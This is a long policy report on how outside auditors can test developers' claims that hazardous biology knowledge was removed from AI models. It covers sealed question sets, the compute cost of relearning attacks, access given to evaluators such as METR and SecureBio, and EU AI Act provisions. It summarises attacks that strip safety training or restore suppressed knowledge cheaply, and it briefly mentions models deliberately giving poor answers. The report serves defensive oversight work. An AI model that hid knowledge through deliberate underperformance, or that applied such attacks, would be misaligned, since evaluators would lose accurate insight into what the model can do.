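| Two-part test with sealed questions | Whether forgetting extends beyond the developer's wording | Does not show which documents the developer used | The auditor's questions, once used |

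An auditor can detect even a small share of misdescribed documents in a forget set by checking a random sample. If 1 per cent of the documents don't fit the developer's description, the chance that 300 random ones all fit is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. The auditor must choose the sample, because otherwise the developer could hand over its best examples.

A hash commitment lets the developer later prove that any single document belonged to the forget set without revealing the others. Before the audit, the developer adds a secret random number to each document, computes a fingerprint of the result, combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and deposits that one. Without the random numbers, someone could guess a short record, such as a telephone number, and check the guess against its fingerprint. The commitment fixes the contents of the set but doesn't prove that the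 developer trained on them.

Full disclosure of the forget set is reasonable when the set is already public or the auditor is a government body cleared to hold it. For other audits of hazardous biology, a description of the set with a hash, a sample and a two-part test would give most of the benefit at much lower risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer says it has removed specialist knowledge of one family of viruses. It deposits fingerprints of the final weights and the forget set, describes the set's scope, and gives the auditor 200 multiple-choice questions like those it used in unlearning. The auditor then writes 800 of its own and deposits their fingerprint with the regulator before running anything, so it can't swap questions after seeing the results. It also replaces any question that unrelated models can answer from the options alone.

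Both the original and the unlearned model are scored on the whole test. The last column gives the unlearned model's above-chance score as a share of the original model's. The figures below are invented.

| 200 questions of each kind | Original model | Unlearned model | Share still showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's questions | 85% | 28% | 5% |
| Sealed: same facts, reworded | 83% | 31% | 10% |
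| Sealed: same facts, in Russian | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Sealed: same facts, in two steps | 65% | 41% | 40% |
| Sealed: other facts within the described scope | 80% | 69% | 80% |

The results on the Russian and two-step questions show that the removal is less complete than the 95 per cent suggested by the developer's questions alone. With 200 questions, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a result 25 points above guessing. The original model's scores also guard against a faulty test, because a bad translation would have lowered them too.

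The last row could mean that the forget set left those facts out, or that it included them and the unlearning failed. To find out which, the auditor can now ask the developer to open the committed set for those facts only, a much smaller request than asking for the whole set at the start.

The competition at EVALITA used a related safeguard. Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on models the entrants had never seen. According to Savelli and colleagues, this prevented entrants from tuning their methods to the results. In an audit, the developer could do such tuning, so the auditor has to keep the questions hidden until the developer has fixed the weights. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the auditor should assume the developer has now seen those 800 questions and write new ones for the next model.

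## Compute, time and skill: auditors compared with attackers

An auditor has to stop testing at some point and report, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep trying to recover the removed knowledge for years. If the auditor has recovered nothing by the time of the report, that result applies only to attackers who would try about as hard and in similar ways. How far an audit's result applies to attackers therefore depends on how much compute, time and skill relearning takes, and how much of each the auditor and the attackers have.

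### What relearning attacks have cost

Che and colleagues found that the attacks recovering the most knowledge were also among those that took the least compute to develop. They measured compute by counting how often each attack ran the model on text (a forward pass) and computed gradients (a backward pass).

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
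| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The counts are only a rough guide to computation because passes differ in how much text they cover. But an auditor limited to searching for prompts probably uses more computation to run a weaker test. A fine-tuning run of 16 steps, covering 128 texts of up to 512 tokens, needs about eight seconds of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Even the 50-step runs that Che and colleagues list would take less than a minute.

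Models trained on filtered data take more compute to attack. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned each of its models for up to 10,000 steps. Of the ten earlier studies it lists for comparison, four used 20 steps or fewer and none used more than 3,000. The paper acknowledges that even 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

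The computation in a training run is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, but does not specify whether this was the time for one run or for all four. If the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second, one run in that time would have used only 10 per cent of it, and four runs about 42 per cent. The same researchers reached 56 per cent in pretraining, so the figure more likely covers all four. Each run would then have taken about 8.5 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor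 working for one hour) rather than 34. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, a run would have cost about 25 dollars rather than about 100.

### The same attack on a frontier model

The next table scales this attack up to a model that uses a trillion weights for each token, and to 50 runs with different settings. It assumes H100 processors at the same price. The lower figure in each range assumes the processors run at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the higher figure assumes 10 per cent.

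| Weights used per token | Operations per run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 50 runs | Cost of 50 runs (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9–35 | 440–1,800 | 1,300–5,300 |
| 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,300–5,100 | 64,000–257,000 | 190,000–770,000 |

The larger set of runs would take 5 to 21 days on 512 processors. This estimate leaves out failed runs, scoring the saved copies and the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. It may still be too high, since a larger model might learn the same material from fewer tokens.

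Memory is a bigger obstacle than cost. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token but need all of them in memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Loading that file alone would take 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training all the weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 560 H100s in total, though low-rank fine-tuning needs far fewer.

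An individual could therefore afford to attack a small model many times, but a full attack on the largest models needs a cluster and people who can run it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars. The 50 runs in the table would still cost less than that, so they would not show what such an attacker could do.

### Data and expertise

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that good training data will become a more serious obstacle for attackers than compute. The WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, although they are meant to be fairly harmless. Someone collecting dangerous material would probably need to be an expert or pay experts. Some of the datasets used in OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss also took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

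This obstacle protects a filtered model much better than one with suppressed knowledge. An attacker who wants to teach a model virology needs virology texts, but one who only wants to undo suppression may need almost none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The data needed for a successful attack is therefore evidence about whether the knowledge was removed. If the attacker first has to collect many specialist texts, the model may well have lacked the knowledge.

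An auditor with the developer's forget set starts with material that an attacker would have to collect. Without it, the auditor may have to spend part of its budget on experts before it trains anything. Auditing a model whose virology knowledge was supposedly removed requires someone who can judge virology answers as well as someone who can run fine-tuning jobs. Coding agents could reduce the engineering work for both auditors and attackers.

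### How attackers pool their efforts

Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer of open-weight models, divide attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build larger systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing comparable to a model developer's. Once anyone removes a safeguard and publishes the altered model, ordinary users can download it. An audit that measures only what a typical user could do by fine-tuning therefore underestimates what that user could obtain.

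Such sharing is already common for models that refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety filters and guardrails. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers needed only about a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training.

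A more recent case involves Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a model close to the frontier. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, an automated newsletter summarising an independent evaluation, a tester reduced the model's refusals from 100 to 5 per cent with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The model kept its main capabilities. The newsletter is a weak source for exact figures, but they are consistent with the earlier cases.

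All these cases involve removing refusals, which is generally easier than restoring missing knowledge. They show that people can quickly and cheaply alter a published model and pass it on, but they aren't evidence that anyone has restored knowledge a developer had successfully removed.

Attackers may also find it easier to switch models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute in which recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If biology follows a similar pattern, attackers may soon be able to download another model that has the knowledge a developer removed. The removal would then protect people only until such a model was released, even if the developer's claim was true.

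### Why many attempts matter

Evaluators who stop testing early can miss what a model is able to do. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate was one in ten, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing no success.

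The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning attacks. Suppose that one in a hundred plausible combinations of training text, learning rate and duration restores the removed knowledge. The chance that an auditor finds none of them in 50 random tries is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If attackers make 500 such tries between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent, and one success is enough because they can share it. The tries would not really be independent, because people copy each other's settings and similar settings give similar results. But a large enough group of attackers will still find a successful attack that an auditor sampling at random misses.

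Knowing the removal method helps most here. If it lets the auditor pick combinations that work one time in ten, the chance that none of 50 tries works falls to about 0.5 per cent. An auditor who was guessing would need more than 500 tries to get the chance that low. On the trillion-weight model, the extra runs would cost roughly 1.8 to 7.4 million dollars. A developer that withholds the method therefore makes a thorough audit more expensive, even if it allows unlimited fine-tuning.

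An attacker needs a model that gives useful and correct help, while an auditor needs only a rise in test score that the same training does not produce in a reference model. An increase of ten percentage points could refute a claim of removal even if it were no use to a terrorist. The auditor also has an answer key and perhaps the pre-removal checkpoint, whereas an attacker who lacks expertise can't easily tell recovered knowledge from confident but wrong answers.

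These advantages are probably enough for an auditor to detect suppressed knowledge with less effort than attackers need to exploit it, at least when it was suppressed with methods like those that Che and colleagues reversed in a few steps. An auditor still can't promise that no future attack will work, because attackers will have tools that don't exist yet, and anyone who has the weights can keep a copy until those tools appear.

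### Who pays for the tests now

Charities, companies and public bodies have funded the published experiments. Che and colleagues used computing from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The tampering tests in *Deep Ignorance* ran on Isambard, a British research cluster, with support from the UK AI Security Institute. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters. Such grants and donations can support research on models with public weights, but a regulator can't rely on them when planning audits.

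Government institutes can already run large tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts on the simulated network, or a billion tokens in total. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. With a trillion active weights, all ten attempts would take up to 2 × 10²¹ operations, about the same as one of the larger fine-tuning runs in the table above. A sweep of 50 fine-tuning runs would take much more compute, and fine-tuning needs different engineering skills from testing.

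Staffing is a constraint as well as money. Charnock and colleagues warn that wider access requires the developer's staff to set up safeguards and support the evaluators, and that staff may have neither the time nor the experience to do this. The researchers suggest common standards, so that each audit doesn't begin with a negotiation, and a single person at the company to coordinate the audit.

### Who should supply the compute

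The developer can most easily afford the processors. The audit runs and the original training use the same model, so their relative computation depends only on the number of tokens. Fifty runs of 305 million tokens total about 15 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of the original computation for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A developer that could pay for the training can't plausibly claim that the audit is too expensive.

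The developer benefits when the auditor finds nothing, and if it controls the processors the auditor uses, it can make that outcome more likely without falsifying any result. It can allow only a few jobs, put them at the back of the queue, or stop the work when the model's release date arrives. It can also give less computing time to an auditor that criticised it in a previous audit.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows the advantage and the drawback of a developer testing its own model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the attack as using OpenAI's "field-leading training stack", which few outsiders could have matched. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for high capability. SecureBio helped with some of the tests, but OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, supplied the processors,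 ran the attack and decided when to stop. The results may be right, but they would be more persuasive if someone with nothing to gain from the release had made that last decision.

A better arrangement would separate paying for the computing from controlling it. Developers could pay into a fund run by a regulator or another independent body, which would set a minimum number of GPU-hours for each audit before any results were known. The auditor would decide how to use those hours and publish how many it used. If the weights must stay on the developer's servers, the developer still has to provide the machines, but the same body could set the auditor's share and record any interruptions. For a model whose weights are about to become public, the auditor could more reasonably use a public cluster.

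An audit's budget should depend on the release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler evaluation for those well below them. They also want full access to the weights for audits of open-weight models, and consider it necessary to test capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning. A reasonable minimum would be the budget that the developer attributes to a capable attacker. If OpenAI considers a million-dollar attack realistic, an audit that spends ten thousand dollars on computing can refute its claim but can't provide much support for it.

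Some of the money should also go towards repeating the audit after release, when new attacks have appeared. The developer of a closed model could still respond to a bad result by withdrawing the model or restricting fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, a bad result can only be used to warn people and inform the next release decision, so most of the testing has to happen before release.

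## What outside testers have been given, and for how long

Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. In that time testers can run existing questions and attacks, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Some testers have since had longer, and one group has studied a developer's internal records for eleven weeks. None of them seems to have had the access that a removal audit needs.

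### Test windows and model versions

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, collected details of outside testing, partly from the companies' answers to a survey. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the table gives the longest time any one tester had. The last row comes from SecureBio.

| Model | Time before release | Deepest access reported |
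|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Under a week | Early copy, through an API |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Version without harmlessness training or filters; early checkpoints |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Safety filters off |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Over 5 weeks | Version without harmlessness training or filters |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Not stated | Version without harmlessness training or filters |
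| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 26 October to 13 November 2026 | Version without biological safeguards |

The testers in the table could only query the models. That is at most the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access, which requires 20 working days. Only xAI certainly gave testers longer than that, and SecureBio had 15. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, although anyone can download both. Google's figures are for a model that came well before the current Gemini 4, so they may not reflect what Google offers now.

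Google and xAI also capped how many queries testers could send. Such caps would matter more in a relearning audit than in most tests. An auditor who put 1,000 questions to ten saved copies from each of 48 fine-tuning runs would need 480,000 answers.

Outside testers are now fairly often given model versions with fewer safeguards. The UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Four companies also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their best internal models and the raw reasoning text, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Charnock and colleagues note that this text can help distinguish a refusal or a deliberately poor answer from a real limit. For example, a model that works out the right virology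 and then gives a wrong answer still has the knowledge.

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, show which outside testers took part in recent tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports testing by METR, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for the 5.2 models also has a section on METR's findings. But testing one release does not guarantee a tester access to the next. Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

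### No public removal audit with weights

There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer giving an outside auditor the weights of an unreleased model to check that knowledge had been removed. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no fine-tuning rights for outside testers. The closest examples are experiments, such as those by Che and colleagues, on models whose weights were already public, and SecureBio's help testing the gpt-oss models that OpenAI had fine-tuned itself.

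One reason may be that developers of the strongest closed models rely mainly on safeguards and make no claim of removal that an auditor could test. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models says that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. It also concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Removal claims matter more for open-weight models, because users can strip out any safeguards. But outside testers often get the weights of those models only when they are released to the public.

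### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented case of an outside tester getting access to more than a model's answers. The work concerned misalignment and the speed of AI research, not removed knowledge, but the same access terms would suit much of a removal audit, especially one checking a claim about filtering.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed a great deal within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to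 give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. A Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further than the lightweight review. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 140 person-days. METR saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, benchmark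 scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a list quoted from the assessment in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models to try them. METR had much deeper information than SecureBio but less access to a model in this assessment.

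Access to private records changed how METR read one of Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. There could be a similar gap between a public claim such as "we filtered hazardous biology" and the private records,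 and an auditor would discover it only from the filter's thresholds and error rates.

Readers of the November assessment cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the company thought it could help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Its table of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked for the full text and was refused on commercial grounds. He asks again for a confidential copy in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026).

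For a removal audit, the right to disclose that redactions were made is worth having, but the auditor should settle which results it may publish before the audit starts. These could reasonably include the number of fine-tuning runs, the scores before and after each attack, and the comparison model's score, because none of them reveals a recipe. Forget sets and filter settings could stay confidential.

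The list of evidence needs the same protection. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. If a developer withdrew the pre-removal checkpoint halfway through a removal audit, the auditor would lose the baseline for its measurements so far. The auditor should at least be free to report the withdrawal and lower its confidence accordingly.

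Long engagements also create ties between testers and companies. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. But one METR team member had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Twenty working days and a relearning audit

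Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a quarter of that time. The 20-day figure covers many kinds of evaluation, so it may not suit an audit that has to train a model repeatedly as well as query it.

The durations below are estimates for a relearning audit of a large model by about five people. They do not come from the code or a completed audit. The range for the main runs is based on the earlier estimate that 50 runs on a model with a trillion active weights would take 5 to 21 days of computing.

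| Stage | Working days (estimate) | Needs the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the claim's scope, the contract and security arrangements | 5–15 | No |
| Write, check and seal the questions; collect training texts | 10–20 | No |
| Confirm the model's fingerprint; score it and the comparison models | 2–4 | Yes |
| Trial runs to find faults in the fine-tuning service | 2–5 | Yes |
| Main fine-tuning runs | 4–15 | Yes |
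| Attacks designed for the disclosed removal method | 5–10 | Yes |
| Repeat the strongest results; experts grade written answers | 3–6 | Yes |
| Write the report; the developer checks facts and asks for redactions | 5–10 | No |

The stages that need the model take 16 to 40 working days in total. Twenty days can be enough if the auditor has its questions ready, the fine-tuning service works and the developer supplies plenty of processors. If the count starts with the contract negotiations, 20 days is too short even by the lowest estimate, because the whole audit takes 36 to 85 days. A regulator that adopts the norm should count from the day the auditor can run its first fine-tuning job.

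Testing a claim that rests on filtering will tend to require an access period near the upper end of the range, because the fine-tuning runs are longer. The developer must also train any reference models before that period begins.

One week would cover the baseline scores and perhaps some trial runs. That may be enough to refute a false claim, because Che and colleagues reversed most of the unlearning they tested within a few steps of fine-tuning. A week with fine-tuning rights is probably more useful for catching weak removal methods than a month of queries. Longer access matters when the first attacks fail and the auditor has to find out whether better ones would succeed.

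### When the window should open

If the audit starts early, the developer may still be changing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 working days before release, leaving the tested version too different from the final one. This risk is greater for removed knowledge than for many other properties because ordinary training can restore the knowledge, as happened with circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could remove a model's virology knowledge, pass an audit, spend two more weeks training the model to be more helpful, and release a version that would have failed.

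Late access leaves too little time to act on a bad result. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant had rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening when the filters around the model were switched off. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new variant refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 17 November.

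This timetable worked because OpenAI could correct the model's refusals within a week. Failed removal takes longer to repair, because the developer has to repeat the unlearning and check for damage to other abilities or, if a filter let too much through, repeat part of pretraining. If testers had found on 13 November that removal had failed, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or withdraw its claim that the knowledge was gone.

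The main audit should therefore begin after the developer has finished the removal and most of its later training, but while there is still time for a second attempt at removal. The auditor could then spend another three to five days (also an estimate) repeating its most successful attacks on the final weights. The auditor can skip this step if the fingerprint of the final weights matches that of the audited version. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the last round of safety tests, so freezing a model for testing is at least possible.

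### Delay, staff and access after release

Developers can reasonably object to the time this takes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. A full window of twenty working days, or four calendar weeks, would have taken up more than a third of that interval. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests can delay a release and take up staff time. A relearning audit would take even more of the developer's staff time than queries do, because someone has to keep the fine-tuning service running.

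Part of the delay is avoidable. The outside audit can run alongside the developer's internal tests, and the auditor can prepare its questions before the model exists. When several releases are built from the same pretrained model, one full audit could cover all of them, but a short retest must follow each new round of training.

For a closed model, the auditor could also keep testing after release. The developer would allow a short test before release, perhaps ten working days, and then keep the same version available for a longer one. Charnock and colleagues favour stable access to a model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

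Release can also make it easier for testers to publish their findings. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI let testers publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but required its consent for work done before release. The released model has all its safeguards, however, so the auditor would have to keep its access to the unprotected version and to fine-tuning. The developer should state in advance what it will do if the longer audit finds the knowledge it claimed to have removed, such as withdrawing the claim or suspending fine-tuning for customers.

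None of this works for open weights, where the auditor has to finish every stage before the developer publishes them. The release date should depend on when the auditor finishes. If a developer cites removal as a reason publishing the weights is safe, 40 working days with the model would be more realistic than 20.

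## What laws and voluntary agreements let an auditor demand

The outside testers of recent models had only what the developer agreed to give, so they could not have insisted on 40 working days or a pre-removal checkpoint. The European Commission can, because *Article 92* of the European Union's AI Act has let it evaluate *general-purpose* AI models since 2 August 2026. These models can do many kinds of task and form part of many other products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details.

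### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds. It can check whether a developer is meeting its obligations under the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

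A developer's claim to have removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model could lead to an evaluation on either ground. If the developer relied on the removal to show compliance, the Commission would have to ask for the supporting records first, and could test the model only if the records didn't settle the question. An investigation of systemic risk has no such condition, but a small open-weight model might not count as having systemic risk even if it contained a lot of virology knowledge.

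The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. It must also state the fines for refusing, which under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may not be able to test a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in development, so Article 92 doesn't yet apply to it. Under that reading, the Commission could never test a checkpoint that didn't go on the market.

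The Commission could reply that the exception covers experiments, not a finished product awaiting launch. Its implementing regulation provides for urgent measures to keep a model off the market, which would make little sense if all the Commission's powers began at release. But an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act, and the Commission could order such a measure without having tested the model. On the wording alone, the developer seems to have the better argument until some version of the model is on the market. If the right to test begins only at release, testing a closed model would be delayed, but people could download open weights before the Commission could test them.

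### Access up to the level of an employee

Article 2 of the regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may request: an API, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The list is open-ended, and access can extend to everything the developer's employees have. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access and some outside-the-box access.

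The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, so the Commission would need to explain why it wanted more than query access. It has a good reason when checking a removal claim, since no finite number of queries can prove that knowledge is missing.

The Commission's decision must specify the tools, components and conditions of access, and may set minimum requirements for speed and volume. Those minimums matter for a relearning audit because collecting the 480,000 answers in the earlier example over 15 working days would mean 32,000 a day. A developer that capped queries far below that rate would probably also breach the regulation's ban on technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

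The Commission can also require the developer to disable logs of the Commission's activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would help an auditor keep its test questions secret when it has to run them on the developer's servers.

### What the Code of Practice promises external evaluators

Developers can also voluntarily accept duties by signing the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Appendix 3.4 describes what every evaluation team should have, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators.

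Appendix 3.4 is more specific than the regulation about access to a model's internals. Evaluators should get, as appropriate, activations, gradients, raw outputs, reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough time (usually at least 20 working days) and a computing budget large enough for repeated runs. Developers may not store or analyse an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

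The Code also lists fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's capabilities and as an attack that safeguards should be tested against. Evaluations must at least match the abilities of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios. If those scenarios include an attacker as well funded as the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the developer would find it hard to justify an evaluation that was only a week of queries.

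But a developer can avoid external evaluation if it classes its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already accepted as safe. The Code calls the accepted model a "safe reference model", whether or not it ever learned the target knowledge. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Unlearning can lower those scores while leaving the knowledge easy to restore. A developer could therefore use untested unlearning to justify skipping the external evaluation that would have shown the knowledge was still recoverable.

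Two further conditions should prevent this. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario, and there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Further training often reverses unlearning, so a developer would struggle to meet these conditions with a low score on a more capable model. But the developer makes the first assessment, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to notice the problem and disagree.

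The Code also excuses a developer that searches early and still cannot find a qualified external evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Technology companies objected during drafting that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act. Meta refused to sign the final text, objecting more broadly that the text's measures exceeded the Act's scope. The legal objection has some merit, because the Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but doesn't say that outsiders must always do it. It is a weaker argument against outside testing of removal claims, because the developer benefits from a weak test.

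### Checkpoints, forget sets and fine-tuning

Neither the regulation nor the Code's rules on access mention forget sets or pre-removal checkpoints. The table is therefore an interpretation of what each text covers, and a developer's lawyers might disagree with several rows.

| Item | Commission's regulation | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | Probably, if employees can use it | Yes, if it exists |
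| Pre-removal checkpoint | Arguable | Arguable |
| Reference model | Perhaps an existing one; no duty to train one | No explicit right |
| Forget set and retain set | Doubtful as access to the model; better through a request for information | Probably, as relevant training data |
| Removal method | The code, yes; settings through a request for information | Perhaps, as technical details |
| Fine-tuning | Yes in practice, if the Commission gets the weights | Yes |
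| Activations and gradients | Yes | Yes, as appropriate |
| Text that a filter removed | Doubtful; better through a request for information | Unclear |
| Computing power | Speed and volume of access, but no stated budget | Adequate budget |

The pre-removal checkpoint is the most important uncertain case. Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that this means the released model, while the checkpoint is a separate model used only in development. The Commission could reply that it may access every element of the model needed for the evaluation. A claim of removal concerns the difference between two sets of weights, and the developer's employees can presumably load both, so the Commission's reading seems better once the later model is on the market. However, nothing in the regulation requires a developer to keep the checkpoint until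 someone asks for it.

If unlearning counts as a safety mitigation under the Code, the version with the fewest mitigations is the one from before unlearning. But the Code's example is a "helpful-only" model, meaning one not trained to refuse, so the drafters may have been thinking of refusals rather than removed knowledge. A developer could supply a helpful-only model that had already undergone unlearning and claim to have complied. The auditor should therefore ask specifically for the checkpoint from before unlearning.

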